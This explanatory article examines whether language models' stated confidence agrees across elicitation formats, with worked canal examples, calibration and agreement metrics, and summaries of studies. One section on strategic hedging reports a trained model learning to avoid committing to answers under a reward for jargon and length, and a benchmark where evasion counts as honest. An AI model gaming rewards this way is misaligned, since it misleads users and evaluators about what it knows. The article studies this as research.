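# Stability of expressed confidence across elicitation formats in language models

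## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be the same across formats?

Confidence elicitation is the practice of getting a language model to show how sure it is of an answer. A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text, and a chatbot writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so users need another signal to tell which answers to double-check. Researchers have found several ways to get one, and the form in which someone asks a model to show its confidence is called an elicitation format. If a model has a definite degree of doubt about a question and reports it honestly, its reports in different formats should roughly agree.

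Take a single question, the year in which the Suez Canal opened (1869), and five formats.

The simplest way to elicit a model's confidence is to ask it a question and look at the wording of its answer. "It probably opened in 1869" contains a hedge, a word or phrase that marks doubt. Answers usually contain no hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) looked at models that had not been prompted to show doubt and found hedges in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

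A user can also ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, such as 90%. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried this both by asking for the answer and confidence in one prompt and by having the model answer in one chat and rate that answer in a separate one. Stated confidence is confidence that a model writes out, as a number or in words.

Token confidence is the probability a model assigns to the token for each option in a multiple-choice question. If the options are 1859, 1869, 1875 and 1882, the probabilities might be 0.14, 0.80, 0.04 and 0.02. The tester reads these directly, so the model doesn't have to write anything about its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used this measure on 1,000 factual questions, each with one correct option and three false ones.

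The tester can also propose an answer and ask the model to judge it, as in "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. True or false?" The written reply gives only one bit, but the model also assigns a probability to the token "True", called P(True). *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the model first produces an answer and the tester then asks in a separate query whether it is true. How finely a yes/no judgment measures confidence therefore depends on whether the tester can see token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

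The last format is a comparison, such as "Which are you surer of, the year the Suez Canal opened or the year the Panama Canal opened?" The model's reply gives only an order between the two questions, without a number. Enough of these choices produce a confidence ranking.

### From credence to report

A phrase and a distribution are different kinds of object, so "the same confidence" needs a definition. A simple model of reporting helps. Write $c(q)$ for the credence in the answer to question $q$: the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a report is supposed to express. The report in format $f$ is then

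$$r_f(q) = g_f(c(q)) + \varepsilon_f(q),$$

where $g_f$ is a mapping that belongs to the format and $\varepsilon_f$ is noise. For an honest percentage, $g_f$ just multiplies by 100. For words it is a staircase. *dynConfiR*, a software package for modelling human confidence judgments, has the standard form: a scale with $K$ levels has $K-1$ thresholds $\theta_i$, and the reported level is

$$C = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \mathbf{1}(c > \theta_i),$$

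with $\mathbf{1}$ equal to one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. A speaker with thresholds at 0.50 and 0.85, and the phrases "I doubt it", "probably" and "certainly", will use "probably" for a credence of 0.72 and also for 0.84. A yes/no answer is the same staircase with one step.

The mapping from credence to token confidence is less obvious with four options. Suppose the model's credence in 1869 is 0.72 and another 0.10 is spread over years that are not listed. Given that the answer is one of the options, the token confidence consistent with these credences is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80, which is higher than 0.72 even though the model's beliefs are the same.

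Noise also enters in several ways. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a model's written report is sampled from a probability distribution over tokens, so a model with a credence of 95% may write 93% on one run and 97% on the next. *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, which studies human judgments, attributes some noise to the conversion of inner confidence into a rating, and adds that the ends of the scale limit this noise, so a rating near 100% has little room to err upward. With yes/no answers, a small fluctuation near the threshold can flip the recorded reply, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes, while the same fluctuation would barely change a percentage.

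The model's weak point is that nobody observes the credence $c$ directly. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they argue that even if credences exist, the usual techniques may fail to track them. A disagreement between two formats therefore has several possible explanations. The mappings may differ, the noise may be large, or one format may have changed the credence by supplying information, such as a list of candidate years. There may also be no single $c$ behind the reports.

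### How much agreement to ask for

The strictest requirement for two formats $A$ and $B$ is equal values, meaning that $r_A(q) = r_B(q)$ for every question $q$, apart from noise. A weaker requirement is equal values after a fixed conversion, meaning that $r_A(q) = h(r_B(q))$ for some non-decreasing function $h$ that is the same for all questions. An even weaker requirement is equal order, meaning that if one question gets higher confidence than another under $B$, it does not get lower confidence under $A$.

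Researchers must choose the conversion between formats beforehand, or fit it on some questions and test it on others. Otherwise, if two formats rank the questions in the same order, without ties, a curve can always be drawn to make their values match, and the match shows only that the order is the same. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) met a related problem in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. Their raw score for a verbal label, such as FAIRLY_CONFIDENT, was the actual accuracy of the answers with that label. Because this is circular, they used a fixed table of values instead.

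The kind of agreement we can fairly expect depends on which two formats are compared. A stated percentage and P(True) are both numbers about one proposed answer, so they can be held to equal values. Token confidence over four options can be held to the same standard if the percentage prompt shows the same options. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses this kind of set-up, showing the model the question, the options and the chosen letter before requesting a number from 0% to 100%.

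Hedging words must be converted to numbers before they can be compared with numeric confidence. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list the common ways to do this: using values that people assign to each phrase, learning a mapping from a small set of graded answers, or having a second model read the phrase in context. "I am not very sure" might be converted to 0.3. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead converts numbers to hedges. It looks up the hedge for each number in a table and fine-tunes the model on the result, so the intended conversion is known from the start.

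A yes-or-no answer can be compared with a percentage only by setting a threshold. If "yes" means more than 50%, then "yes" contradicts a stated 30% but is consistent with both 55% and 99%. A confidence ranking can be compared with other formats only by order, and coarse formats may not determine the order. If a model says "probably" for both Suez and Panama, it can rank either one higher without contradicting itself.

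### Four measures on five canals

Suppose a model gives the opening years of five canals, and a tester collects a stated percentage and P(True) for each answer. The figures in this example are invented.

| Canal | Stated percentage | P(True) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 95% | 0.90 | right |
| Suez | 90% | 0.70 | right |
| Erie | 85% | 0.80 | wrong |
| Kiel | 80% | 0.50 | right |
| Corinth | 70% | 0.40 | wrong |

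Spearman correlation measures whether two formats put the questions in the same order. Rank the items in each format, take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each item, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Only Suez and Erie swap ranks, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. A value of 1 means identical order and $-1$ means reversed order. This formula assumes no ties. Words and yes/no answers produce many ties, so the tester gives tied items their average rank and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Ghosh and colleagues set 0.60 in advance as their threshold for agreement between formats, and none of the three pairs they tested reached it.

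The mean gap measures distance between values:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_A(q_i) - r_B(q_i)|.$$

The average here is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30)/5 = 0.18, so the two formats give nearly the same order but very different values.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, brings in the truth. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers at 70%, 70% should be right. To measure it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weight by the number of answers in it:

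$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b|.$$

ECE is often computed with ten bins, but five canals are too few for that, so we use two, split at 0.50. All the stated percentages fall in the upper bin, where they average 0.84 against an accuracy of 0.60, so their ECE is 0.24. For P(True), the upper bin holds four answers with an average of 0.725 and an accuracy of 0.75. The lower bin holds only the Corinth answer, which is wrong and has a P(True) of 0.40. The ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.10. With a single bin it would be 0.06, so small differences in ECE may only reflect the choice of bins.

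AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones whatever its level. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \mathrm{wrong}} \left(\mathbf{1}(r_i > r_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(r_i = r_j)\right).$$

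Three right answers and two wrong ones make six right-wrong pairs. The percentages order five of them correctly (an AUROC of 0.83) and P(True) orders four (0.67). The percentages discriminate better despite being worse calibrated, which is possible because the two properties are independent. A model that wrote 60% for all five canals would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder case in real models. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, confidence from verbal labels had about half the ECE of confidence from agreement among repeated answers, but also about half its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The verbal values were mostly close to the overall success rate.

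If the answer key changes so that Erie and Corinth are right and the other three answers are wrong, the two formats still agree equally well. Their correlation is still 0.90 and their mean gap is still 0.18, because neither measure depends on which answers are right. But the AUROC falls to 0.17 for the percentages and 0.33 for P(True), and the ECE rises to 0.44 and 0.50, respectively. In both formats, confidence now tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

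### Without an answer key

Agreement is also attractive because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. ECE and AUROC require those answers, which nobody may know for forecasts or for models that outperform their examiners. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing such models for coherence. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the test can't show which. Fluri et al. also suggested that such tests might catch dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth.

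The simplest check is whether the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation sum to 1, but a model that answers 50% to everything always passes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, note that such a forecaster also passes the check that a paraphrase gets the same probability as the original. It would fail a harder check, that the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ equals the probability of both, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. In their data, this conditional check was also far better at identifying accurate forecasters. Its violations correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation check.

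Penalizing a confidence of 0.5 rules out one trivial way to be consistent but leaves many others. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to give coherent values to statements and their negations. The training objective had to include a penalty for staying at 0.5, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 is also coherent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) then proved that a probe can score perfectly on this objective by tracking any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, as long as the probe gives the opposite value to the negation.

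Asking in several formats can reveal information that a check for coherence about negation misses. A model that gives 50% for every claim about a canal passes that check, but if it consistently says it is surer about Panama than Corinth, it had information that the 50% left out. Several groups already look for stability across repeated or reworded questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, asks for each belief three times in neutral terms and records "no belief" if the answers conflict. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) makes robustness to rewording a separate criterion for confidence scores. Comparing formats would still miss a model that hedges in all of them, because its answers would agree perfectly.

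### Honest uncertainty, trained artifact, strategic hedging

Hedging here means expressing doubt or declining to commit, whether or not the model's credence is low. A hedge such as "It probably opened in 1869" can have three different causes.

A model that is honestly uncertain says "probably" because its credence is middling, and it would drop the word for a date it was sure of. The word can also be a trained artifact, a habit that doesn't follow credence. In that case, the model says "probably" whether or not it is sure, because the people who rated its answers liked modest phrasing. Wang and Zhang name this as the main weakness of stated confidence, which may reflect a learned style of communication. Good calibration doesn't rule out such a habit, since a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, a point Keeling and Street take from earlier work.

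Strategic hedging persists because something rewards it or because it passes a check. "Strategic" describes the incentive and does not require any intention in the model. Such incentives are easy to create by accident. For example, the honesty score in Ren and colleagues' benchmark is one minus the rate of lying, and evasive answers do not count as lies. A model that evaded every question would therefore score as perfectly honest, although Ren and colleagues do report evasions separately.

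Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced the effect in a small experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes/no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness or giving an answer at all. The share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy over all questions fell from 50% to 7%. The trained model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, against 56% before training, which is weak evidence that it had not just become worse at law. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, never committing to an answer is a best response to such a reward. Part of the result may be due to truncation, because the responses grew until they hit a 256-token limit and the answer was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk say that they cannot yet distinguish a learned preference for not committing from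 the effect of this limit.

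## How is disagreement between formats measured, and how large is it?

To compare two formats, a tester asks a model the same questions in both and measures how much the reported confidence differs. Published results range from almost no change in reported confidence to almost no relationship between the reports from the two formats. Part of this variation comes from the models, but much of it comes from the test set-up and the choice of statistic.

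### How to run the comparison

The first step is to keep the answer the same across formats. If each format asks for both an answer and a confidence, the model may answer 1869 in one and 1859 in the other, and the two confidence reports are then about different claims. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an extreme case in seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. One system prompt told the models to answer trivia questions and add a percentage. The other listed ten confidence labels and told them to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct. Under the second prompt, the accuracy of five of the models fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%, probably because the prompt never told them to answer anything. A tester would learn very little about confidence by comparing those labels with those percentages.

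A safer design gets the model's answer once and then includes it in every confidence request. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used prompts that contain the question, the options and a line giving the model's previous answer. Each request also needs its own conversation, because a model that can see it already wrote 90% can pick the matching label, and the agreement would then come from copying.

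The tester also has to ask in each format more than once to measure how much the answers vary within it. If a percentage moves by ten points between identical requests, a ten-point gap between a percentage and a label is no evidence of a format effect. Under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable token, repeating a prompt normally gives the same reply, so testers have to use small rewordings instead. In a check of this kind in *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 queries under two wordings of the same instruction, and the two sets of reports correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. A correlation of 0.5 between two formats would be well below that.

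Summary statistics also vary from run to run. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had an expected calibration error of 0.086, with a run-to-run spread of ±0.019. A difference of 0.02 between two formats on this measure could therefore be due entirely to chance.

The tester can fit a conversion from labels to numbers on half of the questions by averaging the percentages that the model gave for answers with each label, so "fairly confident" might become 88%. On the other half, the tester replaces each label with its average and measures the remaining gap. Kumaran avoided fitting by printing a range next to each label, from 0.0–0.1 for "No chance" to 0.9–1.0 for "Almost certain", and using the midpoint as the label's number. However, the prompt then contains numbers as well as words, so the label format is no longer purely verbal.

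The last step is to report level and order separately, using the mean gap for level and the Spearman correlation for order, and calculating both within each model and question set before averaging. The share of unusable replies also belongs in the report. Cacioli could not extract a confidence from 18.8% of trials with right answers and 10.1% of trials with wrong ones, so dropping these trials raises the share of wrong answers among those that remain.

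### Numbers, labels and a choice to pass

Ghosh and colleagues ran the most direct test of agreement between formats. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, four trained to follow instructions and one base model. They gave each model six sets of 500 questions, for a total of 15,000 reports per format. Three sets tested factual recall: PopQA questions about the most popular fifth of the benchmark's subjects, PopQA questions about the least popular fifth, and SimpleQA, a set of short questions written to be hard for models. The other three sets were grade-school arithmetic problems and competition mathematics at two difficulty levels.

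In the first format, the model had to give a whole number from 0 to 100. In the second, it had to choose one of five labels, from CERTAIN down to NO_IDEA. In the third, it could answer or pass, and the prompt gave the scoring: one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass.

| Formats compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
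| Label and answer-or-pass | +0.247 |

All three are far below the study's threshold of 0.60. The 95% confidence interval for the negative correlation runs from −0.111 to −0.030, so the models were very slightly more likely to answer when they had given a lower number.

The scoring makes it possible to check the level as well as the order. If the model's credence in its answer is $p$, the expected score from answering is

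$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-2) = 3p - 2.$$

If $p$ is the model's credence that its answer is correct, answering has an expected score of $3p - 2$ and passing scores zero, so answering is better when $p > 2/3$. At a credence of 90%, answering earns 0.7 points more on average than passing. But 13,121 of the 15,000 numeric reports were 90 or higher, and the models passed on 26.8% of those, or about 3,500 questions. These reports were at least 23 percentage points above the threshold. The payoffs set that threshold, so it isn't open to dispute in the way that the lowest percentage that counts as "probably" is.

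The two reports conflict only if the models understood the scoring and tried to maximise their score, which is far from obvious for a model with half a billion parameters. If they did, the pass was probably the better report, because answering all 842 questions in the study's subset, with 28% of the answers right, would have lost about 1.16 points per question.

These correlations may not generalise to other models, because all five models belong to one family and the largest has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The numeric reports were close to the maximum, leaving little variation for another format to match. The base model almost always used just two of the five labels, CERTAIN and NO_IDEA. The answer-or-pass format has only two values, so even an honest speaker's choices could not correlate perfectly with a percentage.

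Each correlation also pools all the models and question sets, which can hide differences between them. A figure of +0.126 could come from one model with decent agreement and four with none. Pooling can also inflate a correlation. In the same study, verbal confidence and the output of a probe on the models' internal activations had a pooled correlation of 0.086, which rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately for each model and question set. They attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty between the sets. Two signals that both track which benchmark is hard will correlate in pooled data even if they disagree about every question within a benchmark.

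### Seven ways to ask for confidence

*Calibration Is Not Enough* gives a much calmer picture. Its measure of robustness starts from the reports $r_1(q_i), \dots, r_M(q_i)$ that a model gives about question $q_i$ under $M$ different prompts. The researchers take the standard deviation (SD) of these reports, average it over $N$ questions and subtract the result from one:

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1(q_i), \dots, r_M(q_i)\big).$$

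A model whose confidence never moves scores 1.

In one experiment, researchers used seven prompts that differed only in how they asked for confidence. Three asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on scales of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10. Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two switched from numbers to words, offering thirteen phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", once as a plain list and once as lettered options. The researchers used a fixed table to convert each phrase to a number, such as 0.7 for "Likely".

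Average robustness was 0.913 and differed little between the four question sets (0.895 on PopQA and 0.928 on the science questions of SciQ). In a second experiment, the researchers reworded only the request for an answer, not the confidence request, and robustness was 0.986. The average standard deviation was therefore 0.087 in the first experiment and 0.014 in the second, about a sixth as large.

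The second figure roughly measures how much the model's confidence varies when the same rating is repeated. The metric counts only prompts that produced equivalent answers, so the model sees almost the same text in every version when it rates its answer. This makes the figure a useful baseline, because it suggests that most of the 0.087 came from how confidence was elicited rather than from general noise.

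The lowest possible robustness score is 0.5, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so a score of 0.913 is less high than it sounds. Some single questions score 0.5, but averaging over a thousand questions hides them. For example, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters was asked to name the element with the symbol Ti, under ten wordings of the answer prompt. It gave equivalent answers each time, but its stated confidence was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five.

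The researchers also looked at correlations between the seven prompts for a selection of models. Prompts that differed only in their numeric scale or in a single word agreed more on order than prompts that switched from numbers to phrases. Agreement was weaker for models with up to 32 billion parameters than for larger ones, especially with the lettered phrases. So the study found small gaps between formats, but also weaker agreement among smaller models, which are the kind Ghosh and colleagues studied.

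### Small gaps with a low correlation

Both results can be right, because confidence reports that cluster near the top of the scale differ little in value, even if the two formats rank the answers differently. In the invented example below, a model rates five answers in two formats.

| Canal | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Suez | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Erie | 0.95 | 0.95 |
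| Kiel | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Corinth | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The order in B is the reverse of the order in A, so the Spearman correlation is −1, but the mean gap is only 0.048. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so the average standard deviation is 0.024. This gives a robustness of 0.976, which would count as very close agreement between the two formats.

Random confidence reports can also score high on robustness. Suppose each format returns a random number between 0.90 and 1.00, regardless of the question. The average gap is then 0.033 and the robustness 0.983, almost the same as the 0.986 in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, yet the expected correlation between formats is zero. A high robustness score therefore shows that reports stay in the same region of the scale, but not that they carry the same information about individual questions.

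A low correlation between formats also needs careful interpretation, because it can result from a narrow range of reports. If a model's confidence runs from 10% to 100% across questions, a few points of noise barely change the ranking of its answers. If all its reports lie between 95% and 100%, the same noise can change the ranking so much that two formats expressing the same credence look unrelated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of six frontier models on guessing the age of a text's author, makes a similar point about correctness: a nearly constant confidence report cannot correlate strongly with it, however reliable the model is. Some correlation can still be detectable in a narrow range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports had a standard deviation of only 5.7 points out of 100, yet they showed a statistically significant negative correlation with correctness.

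The correlation can also be perfect while the gaps are large, as it would be if a model's numbers in one format were always half its numbers in the other. Which statistic matters depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer reported at 95% needs the level to be stable across formats. If the goal is to pick out the fifty most doubtful answers in a thousand for checking, only their order needs to be stable, and near-constant reports with a low correlation are useless for this.

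Bunching can account for much of the low correlation between numbers and labels in the Qwen2.5 models, but not for the declined bets. A model that states 90% confidence and then declines a bet worth taking at any confidence above 67% has reported two very different levels of confidence, and this happened on about a quarter of the high-confidence questions.

### What a second phrasing changed

Many studies of confidence use a single phrasing, so their conclusions may not hold under another. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, checked this for five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then received a follow-up request about its confidence. The main version told the model to state a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0, and the second asked how confident it was, as a percentage.

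On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, the researchers computed overconfidence as average stated confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Decimal | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.600 | +0.316 |
| Phi-4-mini | +0.608 | +0.700 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.784 | +0.770 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.707 | +0.702 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.673 | +0.648 |

All five models were heavily overconfident under both phrasings, and for four of them the amount of overconfidence changed by less than 0.10. Llama's overconfidence fell by almost half, but that comparison is flawed because the two figures come from different sets of prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the questions in several wordings and kept only those for which at least 80% of the confidence replies contained a readable number. For Llama, three wordings met this standard with decimals and only one with percentages.

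It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that these models are overconfident on hard questions. But the table compares averages, which can match even when the ranking of individual confidence reports changes between formats. The averages also match partly because they are close to the 100% maximum. Gemma-3-4B was right on about 16% of the questions, which puts its average stated confidence at about 94% with decimals and 93% with percentages, so a different phrasing could not raise it much.

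The phrasing had a larger effect on whether the model gave a confidence at all. With one wording of the questions, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for 0.2% of the items in a sentiment benchmark when asked for a decimal, and for 32.4% when asked for a percentage. On a set of school science questions, the shares were 20.6% and 77.6%. A study that used only decimals would have had almost no confidence data for Mistral in some of these conditions, and the few usable replies might not have been typical.

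### Larger and newer models

Kumaran's experiment comes closest to the procedure described above. He tested four models without step-by-step reasoning. After fixing each multiple-choice answer, he used separate calls to collect a label from the ten-step scale, a number from 0 to 100, and a decision to show the answer to a user or abstain. The table gives the Spearman correlations between labels and numbers.

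| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Six of the eight values are well above the +0.126 from the small Qwen2.5 models, and pooling can't have produced them because each comes from one model on one benchmark. None reaches 0.60. The two lowest have confidence intervals that include zero, in Gemma 4's case because 292 of its 296 usable numbers on MMLU-Pro were exactly 100. Gemma 4's labels still predicted its later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.82, so one format may reflect a model's uncertainty even when another is stuck at its maximum.

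Agreement with abstention was also better than in the smaller models. On SimpleQA, numeric confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.88, and labels did so with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80. On MMLU-Pro, numeric confidence predicted abstention for GPT-4o (0.75) and Qwen 3 (0.81) but was near or below chance for both Gemma models. So the slightly negative relation that Ghosh and colleagues found between numeric confidence and abstention does not hold for all language models.

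Formats agree much less on a model's level of confidence than on the order in which it ranks its answers. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt included a sentence urging caution, and on 35% when Kumaran removed it. Neither rate can be taken as the true share of answers the model doubts. Measured calibration also changed with format. For Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro, the expected calibration error was 0.087 with labels and 0.318 with numbers, although only 307 of the 500 numeric replies were usable, so the two samples differ.

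Labels and numbers both predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness in nearly every combination of model and benchmark. The same held for labels in four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, with a median AUROC difference of 0.16. Two formats can therefore agree because both reflect the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain, whether or not the answer is right.

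There is less evidence about the strongest models of 2026, since most evaluations of them ask for confidence in a single format. One exception is *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested three confidence prompts on three reasoning models working on competition mathematics. The rank correlation between prompts was at least 0.932 in each model. But the ranking was of phrases the models use to propose an answer, ordered by average confidence. Averaging over many answers removes most of the noise in single reports, so the correlation could be much lower across individual questions.

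Evaluations that use a single format still show how widely each model's confidence reports vary, which limits how much a comparison between formats can show. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 spread its reports more. When the relevant evidence was buried in other material, GPT-5.6 Sol's 118 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.4 and were right 81% of the time.

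Confidence was spread even more unevenly across models in *EarthRecord* (2026), where models analysed four decades of satellite images and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Gemini 3 Flash reported at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs, GPT-6 Sol in 41.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 1.9%. Near-ceiling confidence like that of the small Qwen2.5 models is thus common but not universal. For a model like Gemini 3 Flash, small gaps between formats would mean little, because most of its reports are already close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.72 on right answers and 0.57 on wrong ones, so a second format would test whether its confidence still differs between questions in the same way.

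## Do hedging words carry the same confidence as numbers?

A tester can convert a hedging word to a number by using the value people give it, the accuracy of the answers that contain it, or how consistently the model repeats those answers. These methods can give very different values for the same word, so the choice of method affects whether words and numbers seem to agree.

### Three values for "likely"

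The oldest way to convert a hedging word into a number is to ask people what probability it conveys. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) cites a survey in which the median reading of "likely" was 0.70 and the middle half of the readings ran from 0.65 to 0.75. A table of such readings gives the word the same value no matter which model uses it.

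The value can also come from the model's own record. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define a word's marker confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it ("marker" is their term for a hedging word). For a word $w$, a dataset $D$ and a model $M$,

$$\mathrm{Conf}(w, D, M) = \frac{\text{right answers containing } w}{\text{all answers containing } w}.$$

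Liu and Cohan use self-consistency instead of accuracy. For each sentence containing a given hedging word, they sample 20 more responses to the same question, and a second model judges whether each response is consistent with the sentence. A consistent response counts as 1, a contradiction as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5, and the average is the model's confidence in that sentence. The word's marker internal confidence is the average of these scores over all sentences that contain it.

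In this invented example, a model used "likely" for the opening years of four canals.

| Canal | Answer | Consistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Suez | right | 19 of 20 |
| Erie | wrong | 18 of 20 |
| Kiel | right | 15 of 20 |
| Corinth | wrong | 12 of 20 |

Two of the four answers are right, so the accuracy value of "likely" is 0.50. The self-consistency value is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.60)/4 = 0.80, and the human reading is still 0.70. Much of the gap between 0.50 and 0.80 comes from the Erie Canal question, where the model gives the same wrong year almost every time.

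A user will interpret "likely" according to the human reading but should interpret it according to the accuracy. Self-consistency is the closest of the three measures to credence, but it is imperfect. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", which had a self-consistency of 1.00. This may be because the judge is given the hedge along with the claim, and such a weak statement is hard to contradict.

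Self-consistency values also change with the questions. These are Liu and Cohan's values for four words from Qwen3-32B. HaluEval asks the model whether a given response contains made-up content.

| Word | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

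The human value of 0.70 for "likely" is too high on SimpleQA and much too low on SciQ. Answers with "possibly" on SciQ are also more self-consistent than answers with "probably" on PopQA, even though "probably" is the stronger word.

### How models read the words

A tester can also ask a model what number "likely" stands for. In 2024, Belem and colleagues found that models interpret such words broadly as people do, but give the same word a higher probability when it comes with a statement they believe than with one they disbelieve. People do this too, but much less. This is a problem for any study that uses a second model to convert hedges in context to numbers, because the numbers may partly reflect whether that model agrees with the claim.

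In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested hedging words without placing them in statements. They gave 19 models 11 words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked ten times for the matching number from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 studies of human readers.

On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and they almost always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The human figure averages two different readings, as some people took "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50.

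The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for "likely", "probable", "unlikely" and "improbable". As a result, their numbers for opposite words add up to closer to 100. The models' total for "likely" and "unlikely" is about 96, compared with 85 for people. The upward shift may be larger for negative words, but the evidence is weak, with an average difference of 2.1 points and p-values of 0.05 and 0.067 on two tests.

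Asking for a short explanation along with the number usually made a model's readings more stable, but some models then misunderstood the task. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50 or 90. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models convert consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, such as 73, and asked for a word or phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model that word or phrase and asked for a number. The roundtrip error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials per model.

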